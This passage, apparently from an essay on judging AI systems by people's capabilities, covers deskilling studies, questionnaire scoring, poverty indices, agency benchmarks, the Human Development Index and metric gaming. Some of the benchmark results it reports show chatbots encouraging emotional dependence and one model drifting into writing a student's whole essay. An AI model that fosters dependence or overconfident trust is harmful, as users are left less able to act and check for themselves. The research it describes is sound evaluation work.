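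The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes "never-skilling", where people fail to acquire a skill, from deskilling, where they lose one they had. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres started using AI regularly, the doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. That would mean about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000, although HMP Global Learning Network gives a plausible range of 16 to 105.

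Other researchers dispute that the doctors lost any skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. If the doctors had become worse at looking, one would also expect them to find fewer adenomas per colonoscopy and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly. A commentary on a different colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results reassuring. In customer service, support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system was down. The evidence from the trials with pupils and consultants that people can fail to learn a skill is therefore much stronger than the evidence from the colonoscopy study that experts lose one.

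### Glasses, wheelchairs and writing

Someone who thinks assisted ability counts could accept all these results and ask why the unaided test should matter. A short-sighted driver doesn't have to prove that she can drive without her glasses. A woman who gets to work in a wheelchair has the capability to get to work. Most accountants can do accounts, even though they couldn't balance a company's books without writing anything down.

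This argument fits the capability approach well, because a capability always depends on outside conditions. Sen counted the bicycle when he judged a cyclist's mobility, and Leila needed a meter to trace a fault. The Ukrainian who built a text-to-speech bot with Claude can now talk with friends, even though the voice comes from a machine.

The BCG Henderson Institute, the consultancy's think tank, applies the same idea to employees, arguing that businesses should increasingly judge the "augmented" worker, meaning the person and the AI together. That makes sense for an employer who only needs working code. But in the consultants' trial, those who had used ChatGPT became worse than the others at predicting which problems it could solve. If workers can't tell when an AI system is wrong, the quality of their assisted work will depend on someone else checking it.

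A tool can give someone an ability even if it does the work for them, rather than only helping as glasses do. An electric wheelchair does the work of moving, and it still gives its user mobility. Whether a chatbot gives someone an ability they value depends on whether they want the result or want to be able to do the work. Farid wants to know what his landlord's letter says, so a tool that reads it to him is enough. Ines enjoys writing letters, so a chatbot that wrote better ones would not give her what she values. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, hopes that people will think about "which skills people want to maintain and which they’re willing to outsource", as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*.

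A bigger difference between glasses and an AI system is who controls them. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can change it overnight, raise the price for existing users and see what they use it for. An optician can't do the equivalent with glasses a customer has already bought. London and Heidari point out that relying on a system for something important makes the situation high-stakes, even if it wasn't before, because the person is now vulnerable to the system's faults.

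### When help wrongs the person helped

London and Heidari describe five ways in which someone who seems to be helping a person can wrong her. In each, she ends up acting on someone else's goals or judgement instead of her own:

| Wrong | What the other party does | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Limits her options for her own good without sufficient reason | A son installs a system to monitor his mother's safety, although she cares more about privacy |
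| Coercion | Uses force, or threatens to make her worse off, without a right to do so | A job site shuts out applicants who won't hand over sensitive data |
| Deception | Controls what she knows so that she chooses what he prefers | The son hides how much the system records |
| Exploitation | Uses her for someone's material gain, by steering her choices or by treating her unfairly | A social media platform profits from use that damages her health |
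| Domination | Has enough power over her information or circumstances to get the choice he wants, whatever her own goals | Someone who controls what a platform displays wins users over to a political movement |

They treat domination as the general case, with the other four as forms of it.

Paternalism is sometimes justified. In one of London and Heidari's examples, a man deep in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows where he wants to go, has no time to explain and uses only mild force. An AI tutor that doesn't give answers, like the more successful one in Turkey, also limits its users for their own good. A school can decide to limit children this way. But Tomas is an adult, and the company has plenty of time to tell him that copying answers won't prepare him for the exam. By their standard, it should do so and let him choose. It could offer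 a hints-only setting, which he could switch on before a late shift leaves him too tired to resist asking for the answer.

Their account of domination helps explain why depending on a provider is worrying. Suppose Tomas becomes a repairman and relies on an AI system to diagnose washing machines. He earns $3,000 a month with it, before paying for it, and would earn $1,400 without it. If no other system can do the job, he is better off keeping it at any price less than $1,600 a month. The provider could charge him nearly that much, or keep the price at $20 and demand his customers' addresses.

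A rival system of the same quality for $25 would take away most of that power, and so would Tomas's own skill. If he learnt to diagnose most faults himself and could earn $2,700 without AI, he would pay at most $300 for it. His unaided ability would therefore protect him even if he used the AI system every day.

London and Heidari's definition leaves it unclear whether a company that has such power but never uses it already dominates its customers. They count a threat as coercion only if the person making it has no right to carry it out, and companies usually have the right to change their prices, so not every price rise is a wrong. Their job site example is also hypothetical. But an evaluator can record how dependent Tomas is without deciding whether the company has wronged him.

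### The freedom to decline

People may also depend on AI because everyone around them has stopped offering an alternative. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella addresses this in *AI and Social Justice*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2023. She argues that AI now helps determine whether people have some of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, so a just society must give everyone access to AI. That access includes a computer, fast internet, basic software, and an education in how AI works and where it fails. People must also be free to opt out, because a capability is something they may choose not to use. She suggests that members of groups harmed by biased algorithms should be able to appeal decisions made with AI, or to veto its use altogether.

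The first step of her argument overlooks people who benefit from AI that others use. One of her examples is AI that helps to coordinate rescues after natural disasters. Rescuers with good AI could save a villager who has never owned a computer. Her case for a freedom to decline doesn't depend on that step, though.

A veto is harder to defend than an appeal. If a hospital uses AI to rank patients waiting for a kidney, one patient's veto could change everyone's place in the queue. Letting her ask a doctor to check her own place would affect others much less.

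Compulsory use can improve what people achieve while reducing their choices. Suppose Leila joins a firm whose electricians each repair an average of four faults a day, which rises to six when the firm makes everyone use an AI system. Customers get their power back sooner and the electricians earn more, but Leila, who likes to work out the fault herself, can no longer work that way. She can move if other firms leave the choice to their staff. But if they all require AI, her capability set no longer includes working without it, and someone who looked only at pay and repairs would see only progress. She could also lose that option without any rule, if customers always hired whoever could come soonest.

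Leila's loss may be worth accepting, because families without electricity have a claim too. The case for a freedom to decline is weakest when declining could harm other people. A doctor who refused to use AI that found more cancers would be risking her patients' health, whereas someone who writes her own letters risks very little. Declining also takes skill as well as permission. If Leila used the system for ten years and forgot how to trace a fault, she couldn't make use of a new rule allowing her to work without it.

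### With the tool, without it, and for how long

An evaluator therefore has to find out how much a person can do with the tool, how much she can do without it, and how secure her access is. Add Nadia, who is blind and uses an app to read her post, to the two students at the end of term:

| Person | With AI | Without AI | Security of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 9 of 10 wiring problems | 8 of 10 | Free access ends next month |
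| Tomas | 9 of 10 wiring problems | 2 of 10 | Free access ends next month |
| Nadia | 10 of 10 letters | 0 of 10 | Runs on her own phone without internet, and two other apps work as well |

Leila and Tomas look equal in the scores with AI. Nadia has gained more than either of them and is unlikely to lose what she gained, but the scores without AI show no gain for her.

A person's score with AI can't be used to estimate their score without it. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help later did worse without it than expected from their earlier scores, while those who had never asked did better than expected.

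Combining the numbers into one would also hide how much Tomas depends on the tutor. If he could use it on 95% of days, his expected score would be 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 2 = 8.65, and Leila's would be 8.95. These scores are almost equal, but if the company closed the service for good, Leila could still work as an electrician and Tomas couldn't.

Which score matters most depends on the ability. For reading the post, Nadia's score with the app matters most, as long as her access is secure. For finding a dangerous fault in a house with no power or phone signal, the electrician's score without AI matters most.

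## How capabilities can be measured

An examiner can record what Leila and Tomas do with and without the tutor because both of them try the problems. But if Leila turns down a job to look after her father, the job is still part of her capability set, even though an evaluator sees only that she is at home. Evaluators have to find out about unused options indirectly. They can treat what people do as a sign of what they can do, ask people what they could do, or offer them an option and see who takes it.

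### Watching, asking and offering

Until recently, most researchers who wanted to measure capabilities measured functionings instead. *Do capability and functioning differ?* (Al-Janabi, 2017) gives the example of using whether people have been assaulted to judge how well they can avoid harm. This is reasonable because hardly anyone wants to be assaulted. Functionings are a much worse guide to whether people can vote, marry or use a chatbot, because many people who could do these things would rather not.

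Asking people directly can reveal the options they turned down. But some scholars doubt that people know what they are capable of, and people may not distinguish what they can do from what they do. To test this, Al-Janabi adapted ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire about five areas of life, so that people rated both what they were able to do and what they did in each area.

The 943 people who replied gave the same rating to what they could do and what they did in 86% of cases. They rated what they could do higher in 12%. In the other 2% they said they did more than they were able to, which is contradictory. Of those who completed every question, 34% reported at least one area where they could do more than they did, most often in achieving things and least often in love and friendship.

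On average, then, what people do seems to be a fair guide to what they can do, but the errors are systematic. People with and without degrees reported very similar functionings, while those with degrees reported higher capabilities. An evaluator who recorded only functionings would miss most of that advantage. Al-Janabi suggests that the choice between the two measures could affect public budgets, because education could look like better value if the aim is to expand capabilities, and health care if the aim is to improve functionings.

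The respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis, and three-quarters were women, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. A bigger problem is that Al-Janabi didn't ask why people did less than they could. Among those caring for the relative who had been ill, 24% said they could achieve more than they did, compared with 16% of the others. A carer who has a job offer but prefers to stay at home could give the same answers as one who would achieve more if someone else could do the caring, even though only the first is currently able to take a job.

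Offering people an option and seeing who takes it avoids relying on what they say about themselves. Suppose 100 people in a remote village never vote. At the next election the council provides a free bus, and 30 of them vote. Some may only have needed a reminder, so the council also sends a reminder, without a bus, to a similar village, where 10 of 100 non-voters vote. Distance probably stopped about 20 of the 30 from voting before.

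We learn much less from the test about the 70 who stayed at home. Some may not care about politics, but others may face obstacles that a bus doesn't remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who lives close to a polling station but lacks the real freedom to vote because she risks violence if she does. Turning down an offer is good evidence of choice only if the offer removes every serious obstacle. A free trial of a chatbot in Farid's dialect would meet that standard only if his brother also let him have the phone.

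An exam can test skill, for example by giving someone a faulty circuit and seeing whether they can find the fault. But it doesn't show whether anyone would hire them. To study how employers choose, economists sometimes send them pairs of invented applications that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's surname, and compare the replies.

### A questionnaire with five questions

ICECAP-A is the best-developed attempt to measure capabilities by asking people about them. Its designers interviewed 36 people to find out what mattered most in their lives and another 18 to settle the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The questionnaire has one question for each of five capabilities, with answers that begin "I am able to" or "I can have". On independence, for example, people choose whether they are able to be completely independent,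 or independent in many things, a few things or none.

To turn the answers into a score, someone has to decide how much each level is worth. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, asked 413 randomly chosen British adults. Five questions with four levels each can describe 1,024 different lives, too many for anyone to judge, so each person saw 16. One might combine complete independence and a lot of achievement with little love and no enjoyment. The person then picked the best and the worst thing about that life. If people keep choosing "a lot of love, friendship and support" as the best thing, even when the alternative is complete independence, it must be worth more to them. From thousands of such choices, Flynn and colleagues estimated these values:

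| Capability | Level 1 (none) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (full) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: feeling settled and secure | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment: love, friendship and support | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy: being independent | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement: achieving and progressing | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

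A person's score is the sum of five values, one from each row of the table. It is 0 for someone at the bottom level in every row and 1 for someone at the top level in every row. In an example from Flynn and colleagues, a person's levels rise from 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1, in the order of the table, to 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2, and their score rises from 0.317 to 0.818.

Steps near the bottom of the scale add more to a person's score than steps near the top. If a chatbot that reads letters aloud helps Farid go from being independent in a few things to many, his score rises by 0.072. Someone who goes from being independent in many things to complete independence gains only 0.032. An evaluator who added up scores would therefore give more credit to a tool that helps people with few options, without needing a special rule for them.

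The ICECAP-A questionnaire can also record benefits other than health, such as independence. Flynn and colleagues compare a treatment that slightly improves an older person's health with a wheelchair that leaves her health unchanged but lets her get about. The treatment would score higher on a measure of health alone, which would miss the independence she gains from the wheelchair.

Five broad questions, however, are too coarse to measure the effects of most AI products well. *Capability of well-being* reports that the average score in Hungary was already 0.89, and that the top level was the most common answer to every question except the one about achievement. People already at the top level can't record a gain. Even if learning to trace faults took Leila from achieving in many aspects of life to achieving in all of them, her score would rise by only 0.022.

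A large trial could still detect effects of that size. If scores varied as much as they did in Hungary, researchers would need about 660 people with the tool and 660 without it to have a good chance of detecting an average gain of 0.02. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many, and five questions take little time to answer. A small charity probably couldn't, and would do better to test the particular skill it teaches.

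Researchers also need to survey people before they start using an AI system, because their memories of life without it may be inaccurate. Someone who likes her new chatbot, for example, may remember her old life as harder than it was. In *Estimating loss in capability wellbeing*, adults in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands rated their lives during the pandemic and, from memory, before it began, because nobody had known to ask them beforehand. A company knows when it will launch a product, so it can survey people first.

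### Counting people who lack several things at once

An average score can rise while the people with the fewest options gain nothing. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method that starts from those people. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of indicators and, for each, a level below which a person counts as deprived.
2. Count how many deprivations each person has.
3. Set a cutoff. People with at least that many deprivations count as poor, and everyone else's deprivations drop out of the calculation.
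4. Multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of indicators in which poor people are deprived.

The United Nations Development Programme's global Multidimensional Poverty Index combines ten indicators, such as nutrition, schooling and electricity. Because the index only combines data, it measures capabilities only if its indicators do. Schooling is a functioning, and electricity is a resource.

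Suppose ten people rely on a town's advice office. An evaluator checks whether each of them can understand official letters, claim benefits, see a doctor in time, appeal against a decision and find paid work. All five abilities count equally, and a person counts as deprived if they lack at least two. At first, four people lack the first three. The office then replaces its staff with a chatbot. One of the four uses it well and can now do everything on the list. The other three can't explain their needs to it. They still lack the first three abilities, and without the staff's help they can no longer appeal either.

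| | Before the chatbot | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are poor | 4 of 10 = 0.4 | 3 of 10 = 0.3 |
| Average share of indicators in which they are deprived | 3 of 5 = 0.6 | 4 of 5 = 0.8 |
| Index | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

Fewer people are poor, but they are more deeply poor, and the index stays the same because the town has twelve deprivations out of a possible fifty both before and after. The council could announce that poverty had fallen by a quarter, while its critics could reply that the poorest residents were worse off. Publishing the two shares separately would show that both were right. Publishing the count for each indicator would be more useful, because it would show that everyone could appeal before the chatbot arrived and three people now can't.

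The cutoff also affects the verdict. With a cutoff of four instead of two, nobody would have counted as poor at first, and the index would have risen from 0 to 0.24. With a cutoff of two, the index would not change if any of the other six residents lost only the ability to appeal.

### Who sets the weights

Even giving all five indicators equal weight is a judgement about what matters, and the choice of weights can determine whether the council seems to have made a mistake. If being able to appeal counted twice as much as each of the other indicators, the index would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, and the chatbot would seem to have done harm. If it counted half as much, the index would fall from 0.27 to 0.23, and the chatbot would seem to have helped.

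ICECAP-A gives this power to the general public, which keeps it away from companies and experts with an interest in the result. But the public doesn't agree. Flynn and colleagues found that their respondents fell into two groups of similar size. One cared most about attachment, and the other about stability, with autonomy a close second. Suppose an AI assistant makes a woman completely independent, when before she was independent in many things. She also sees less of her friends, and goes from having a lot of love, friendship and support to having quite a lot. The values that Flynn and colleagues estimated for each group give different verdicts:

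| Whose values | Gain in autonomy | Loss of attachment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that put attachment first (216 people) | 0.154 | 0.379 | Worse off |
| Group that put stability first (197 people) | 0.405 | 0.276 | Better off |
| Published average | 0.032 | 0.039 | Slightly worse off |

Each row has its own scale, so the two figures in a row can be compared only with each other. The average makes the change look almost neutral, though nearly everyone surveyed would have had a clear opinion about it.

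People's circumstances may also affect their weights. Respondents with less love and friendship tended to put less weight on attachment. Flynn and colleagues couldn't tell whether these respondents had fewer friends because they cared less about friendship, or had learnt to care less because they had few friends, which would be an adaptive preference.

Weights estimated in one country may not suit another either, and Flynn and colleagues advise researchers elsewhere to estimate their own. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* used the British weights to score Chinese parents because China had none. The Chinese questionnaire replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness", so the study applied the British weight for attachment to a slightly different question.

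An evaluator can sometimes rank two lives without exact weights. The person whose levels rose from 2, 1, 2, 3 and 1 to 4, 3, 3, 4 and 2 improved on all five, so the second life ranks higher under any sensible weights. The evaluator needs weights only to say how much better it is. Ranking is also possible when people's weights differ but give the same order. If the woman with the assistant had started out independent in only a few things and become independent in many, both groups would have judged her better off despite the loss of support.

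A partial ranking of this kind is enough to choose between two options when one comes out ahead on every reasonable set of weights. It can't settle whether the advice office's chatbot was a good idea, because one resident gained and three others lost. But if the council kept the chatbot and brought back one clerk to help with appeals, one resident would be better off than under the old arrangement and nobody would be worse off. The council could then prefer the new arrangement without deciding how much an appeal is worth, provided it could afford the clerk. A funder dividing a budget among twenty projects also needs to know how much better each one is, and she should publish the weights she uses.

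### Twelve people and three health tools

Few researchers have tried to apply any of this to AI systems. In *CARE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt. They compared three sources of information about sexual and reproductive health: Layla's Got You, a contraception chatbot that gives fixed replies to keywords; OpenAI's GPT-4o mini; and Google Search. Each of 12 participants looked up one question, such as whether birth control causes depression, and spent up to ten minutes with each tool. The researchers interviewed the participants and sorted their comments under headings from Nussbaum's list.

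They found that the same feature could help one person and hinder another. Google's list of sources let some participants choose whom to believe. A non-binary participant used it to find organisations that openly supported people like them. Another found that understanding so many separate statements took too much effort. ChatGPT's answers were easier to act on, but its assured tone discouraged some people from checking them. One said she knew she couldn't really trust it, but "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it." The non-binary participant, who was more sceptical, asked ChatGPT for statistics, got links to studies and still wanted to check them.

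A usability survey would normally count high trust as a success. Zhong and colleagues are right that trust can be a problem if it stops people from checking medical advice, and that an average rating would hide opposite effects on different people. Their suggestion that all three tools would pass ordinary usability tests is less convincing. They didn't run such tests, and several participants complained that Layla kept repeating itself, which any usability survey would have picked up.

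Twelve people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If a feature confuses one user in ten, there is a 28% chance that a random sample of twelve will include nobody it confuses. These twelve were also highly educated, and only three of them researched each question. Zhong and colleagues base their conclusions about non-binary users on one person. The differences they attribute to gender or professional background could easily come from the question, the person's mood or something else about that person.

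*CARE* studies people, but it records their impressions of a tool more than their capabilities. One man said he had to approach the subject in the third person because he could never use an IUD. Zhong and colleagues count this as a constraint on his bodily integrity, although no tool had caused it. To measure a capability, they could have asked participants facing a real decision whether they could now choose a contraceptive, get an appointment and pay for it. They could then have followed those participants for a few months to see what happened.

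### Benchmarks with simulated users

Other researchers have simulated the people, which makes large tests much cheaper. For *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), one AI model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and another graded the replies of 25 chatbots. The test covers six behaviours that may support people's agency, which Sturgeon and colleagues define as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. It checks whether a chatbot asks clarifying questions, respects unusual values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and avoids posing as a friend or partner.

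In one test, a statistics student asks for help working out why a number keeps falling, but doesn't want to be given the explanation. Each reply starts with ten points, losing seven if it gives the answer and four if it doesn't ask guiding questions. The 25 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 34% on encouraging learning. Most explained the steps and then gave the answer.

Some of the marking is open to dispute. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and someone who asks which job to take may want a recommendation. The 468 people who marked a sample of the replies agreed only weakly with one another (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the results as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise.

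*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), is a much larger test. It has 809 metrics, including 40 adapted from *HumanAgencyBench*. For each metric, a simulated teenager or adult holds six conversations with each of ten models, and an AI judge decides whether a particular good or bad behaviour occurred. Conversations run to six turns because some failures appear only gradually. For example, one model began by asking a student for ideas and ended by supplying a complete essay.

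The models showed the good behaviours in 69% of conversations and avoided the bad ones in 53%. They did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 46% and 16%. In tests of emotional dependence, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. With real users, such encouragement could inflate usage metrics. But the simulated users deliberately pressured the models, so these percentages don't measure how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

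The same weighting problem arises here on a larger scale. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count every conversation equally in their main totals, so a topic's influence depends on how many metrics someone happened to write for it. One existing benchmark, KORA, supplies 74 of the 349 metrics for bad behaviour, while a benchmark on legal questions supplies five. The team says in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that it imposes no single weighting and names no best model. But the sample "nutrition labels" on the project's home page give each model one overall grade, which requires weights.

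The home page also describes *ImpactBench* as measuring "AI's impact on human well-being". The team's longer introduction more accurately calls the metrics "behavioral proxies". Like *HearsayBench*, *ImpactBench* and *HumanAgencyBench* measure how a model behaves towards imaginary people, so they don't measure any real person's capabilities.

A model's behaviour can still be useful evidence of how it will affect its users. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot that gave answers harmed pupils' learning and the one that gave hints did not, so it makes sense to reward models for giving hints. But the effect of a hint depends on the pupil. Google's tutor in Sierra Leone mostly asked guiding questions, so it would probably have scored well for encouraging learning, but the weakest pupils gained little or nothing from it.

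MIT Media Lab regards linking the scores to real outcomes as an essential next step. Researchers could start by randomly assigning students to a version of a tutor that scores well on the learning metrics or one that scores badly, then testing all the students without the tutor. They would need to include enough weak students to report that group's results separately. If the higher-scoring version taught both weak and strong students more, developers could use the benchmark to screen each new version before release and repeat the trial with real students only occasionally. If it helped only the strong students, the benchmark would need a different test for beginners.

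## Whether capability measures should replace the others or stand beside them

Companies will keep counting users, however well researchers learn to measure capabilities. Evaluators could ignore the usage figures or report them alongside capability measures. Economists have faced a similar choice over national income. In 1990 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) began publishing the Human Development Index (HDI) as an alternative to gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents.

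### One number to compete with another

UNDP scores each country from 0 to 1 on health, education and income. Each score is (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum). The worked example in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) is Benin:

| Indicator | Benin | Range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 60.8 years | 20 to 85 | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect | 10.4 years | 0 to 18 | 0.578 |
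| Schooling adults have had | 3.2 years | 0 to 15 | 0.213 |
| Income per person | $3,806 | $100 to $75,000 | 0.550 |

The two schooling scores average 0.396. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar probably expands a poor person's capabilities more than a rich person's. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 therefore adds as much to the income score as going from $20,000 to $40,000. The HDI is the cube root of the product of the three scores, (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515. A simple average would give 0.525. The cube root is lower because it penalises uneven scores.

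UNDP calls its Human Development Index scores proxies for capabilities, since a long life is a functioning and income is a resource. It also publishes a version that lowers countries' scores for inequality, which reduces Nepal's from 0.622 to 0.437. But the data on health, schooling and income come from different sources, so even this version can't show whether the same people lack all three.

Sen helped devise the Human Development Index, but he had thought a single number too coarse, according to Harvard Magazine's *Amartya Sen proposes a measure of poverty that looks beyond income*. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who launched UNDP's reports, disagreed. In his 1998 *Obituary* of Haq for The Independent, Sen recalled Haq's argument that people would go back to GNP whenever they needed a summary, however many tables UNDP gave them. Haq therefore wanted a measure "of the same level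 of vulgarity as the GNP" that took some account of how people live.

Sen came to see the Human Development Index (HDI) as "a kind of appetizer" for the tables. But in *A Decade of Human Development*, Sen (2000) still wrote that concentrating too much on the HDI was "a great mistake". He valued the reports because they drew attention to many aspects of life at once, and he thought the public should debate how much weight each deserves.

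The HDI became well known without displacing national income. Haq had hoped it would improve on GNP or at least supplement it, and he was willing to include income in the index. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP still describes GDP as "the number by which the world judges itself". The group proposes 31 indicators to complement GDP, along with a few headline figures for the public. It also says that judging AI only by its contribution to GDP "would be myopic".

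A second measure can change decisions. Harvard Magazine reports that 39% of Ethiopians and 46% of Uzbeks were poor by the World Bank's income standard of the time, $1.25 a day. The figures were 90% and 2% by the Multidimensional Poverty Index. An aid agency that looked only at income would have treated the two countries as about equally poor.

### The UN's report on AI

UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report is about AI. Its overview, *A matter of choice* (2025), argues that the question to ask is "what choices can be made so AI works for people", and judges AI by whether it expands people's choices and freedoms. It objects to benchmarks that treat human beings as competitors for a model to beat. It recommends supplementing them with benchmarks of AI's contribution to human development, but doesn't specify what those would measure.

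The overview reports a survey of more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. Some of its questions measured use. About 20% of respondents already used AI, and in all but the most developed group of countries, about two-thirds expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. Another question, which comes closer to measuring freedom, asked people how much control they had over their lives and how much they expected to have in five years, as AI became more common. Older people expected to lose more control than younger people did.

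These answers are predictions, and people can be wrong about how much control they have. Asking again in five years would show whether people felt they had lost control, but not whether AI was the reason.

The HDI can't show AI's contribution to human development either. Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) reports that the global figure rose by only 0.001 in 2025, about a fifth of its usual annual rise before the pandemic. War, hunger and the climate all affect the index, so nobody could work out AI's share of a change that small.

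UNDP creates new measures when it takes up a new subject. Its *Human Development Report 2026* is about people and nature, and Xinhua reports that it introduces an index of how accessible, respected and safeguarded nature is. Countries at the top and bottom of the HDI score almost the same on it, 0.61 and 0.62. A separate index of what people can do with AI might also give results that the HDI would not predict, if UNDP could agree on what to include.

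### Why some people would stop counting use

When an organisation rewards people for raising a number, they find ways to raise it that don't serve the purpose the number was chosen for. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If an AI company rewards growth in use, the easiest way to increase it may be to make users dependent.

Suppose a company tries two versions of a tutor on 1,000 students each. The first gives hints, and by the end of term 600 students can trace a fault unaided and stop using it, while the other 400 continue. The second gives answers, so only 200 learn to trace a fault and 800 still need the tutor. Retention is 40% for the first version and 80% for the second, because students like Leila count as lost customers and students like Tomas as loyal ones. A manager with a retention target would choose the second version, even if nobody at the company wanted students to learn less.

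Retention is most misleading for tools that people should eventually be able to do without, such as a tutor or a job-search service. It is less misleading for other tools. If Farid keeps using an app that reads his letters to him, it is probably still doing what he wants.

The history of the Human Development Index gives critics of usage metrics another reason to drop them altogether. If people keep relying on a convenient number even when a better one appears beside it, reporting capabilities alongside user counts may change little.

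But a company can collect a number without rewarding anyone for raising it. The tutoring company could keep its usage logs and base bonuses on what students can do unaided. This would preserve the information and remove much of the incentive to make students dependent. Haq's experience suggests that the company should also publish a result as simple as a user count. For example, it could report that 60 of every 100 students offered the tutor can trace a fault, compared with 45 of every 100 similar students who weren't offered it.

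### What usage figures are good for

About 1.6 million farmers in six countries use FarmerChat, an AI advice service from Digital Green. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, describes how the team improves the service. Removing a long registration form increased the number of people completing sign-up by 21%. When a phone company waived data charges, farmers asked 31% more questions, although the waiver may not explain all of the rise. The team could learn both of these results without the delay and expense of following farmers through a harvest.

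Usage figures can also help to show where a project is failing. Imagine that a charity offers an advice service to 1,000 farmers in each of two districts:

| Number of farmers who | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Are offered the service | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use it | 200 | 800 |
| Get good advice | 180 | 720 |
| Act on the advice | 150 | 150 |
| Earn more as a result | 100 | 100 |

A study of incomes alone would find the same benefit in both districts. The other figures show that most northern farmers never use the service, perhaps because data costs too much. In the south, most get good advice but don't act on it, perhaps because they can't afford the seed it recommends. Cheaper data might help in the north but would do little in the south.

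Evaluators may also spot harm early by reading the logs. If hundreds of farmers ask why their plants' leaves turned brown after spraying, the charity should check its pesticide advice at once, because an evaluator who waited for the harvest would find the problem too late to save the crop.

Usage figures are easy to misread. FarmerChat users who looked at visual stories had longer sessions on average, but the Center for Global Development acknowledges that they may have been confused rather than more interested.

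### Four levels of evaluation

The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* presents the four-level framework behind the playbook that the fund published with the Center for Global Development and the research organisation IDinsight. The Center for Global Development sets a minimum standard for each level, and FarmerChat shows how far one team has got:

| Level | Minimum evaluation | FarmerChat |
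|---|---|---|
| Model | Experts compare its answers with at least 30 to 50 ideal ones, and the team checks safety | In one test of crop advice, the share of correct material it retrieved rose from 0.26 to over 0.5 |
| Product | Count who uses it once and who returns | 16 million interactions |
| User | Combine a record of behaviour with a short survey, check both against outside evidence, and track a warning sign of harm | In a Kenyan survey, about 7 in 10 users said they had acted on its advice |
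| Impact | Compare users with a similar group, including results for subgroups, and record the version tested and the cost of collecting the data | Randomised trials under way |

Capability enters mainly at the impact level, where the Center for Global Development tells evaluators to measure "real welfare or capability gains". A test of learning can show a new skill, but figures on health and income cannot fully show what options people have. Suppose a farmer learns to grow vegetables for market but keeps planting maize because she wants to feed her family from her own land. Her income doesn't change, but she now has another way to earn a living. An evaluator would have to ask her what she could grow and sell, or test it.

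Some of this can appear earlier, because evaluators at the user level may ask what people have learnt. But user surveys and logs leave out people who never start using a service. Women make up only 35% of FarmerChat's users, and interviews suggest that some women distrust it because men dominate farming. To find out what the service does for women, evaluators need to follow everyone they offer it to, including those who decline.

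Evaluators disagree about when to measure impact. Abrol and colleagues warn funders against asking for impact studies too early. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends an impact study as soon as the model and product work as expected. The team would then improve the product through quick experiments, using substitute measures where necessary, and run another impact study once enough had changed.

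An advantage of IDinsight's order is that the first study can show which quick measures are worth trusting. If farmers who asked follow-up questions earned more, the team might use follow-up questions as a sign of success. But the team could then increase the number of follow-up questions by making first answers incomplete. A team should therefore repeat the impact study after working hard to raise a quick measure, even if little else has changed.

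### When people game capability measures

Capability targets can also produce perverse results. UNDP argues that education should focus on what pupils learn rather than on "simply increasing years of schooling", yet the HDI counts years of schooling. If Benin kept every child in school for one more year, its expected schooling would rise from 10.4 to 11.4 years and its HDI from 0.515 to 0.527, even if the children learnt nothing that year.

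A company could exploit its choice of whom to count. Suppose two tutoring firms each enrol 100 students:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the course | 40 | 80 |
| Pass the exam | 32 | 48 |
| Pass rate among those who finish | 80% | 60% |
| Pass rate among all who enrol | 32% | 48% |

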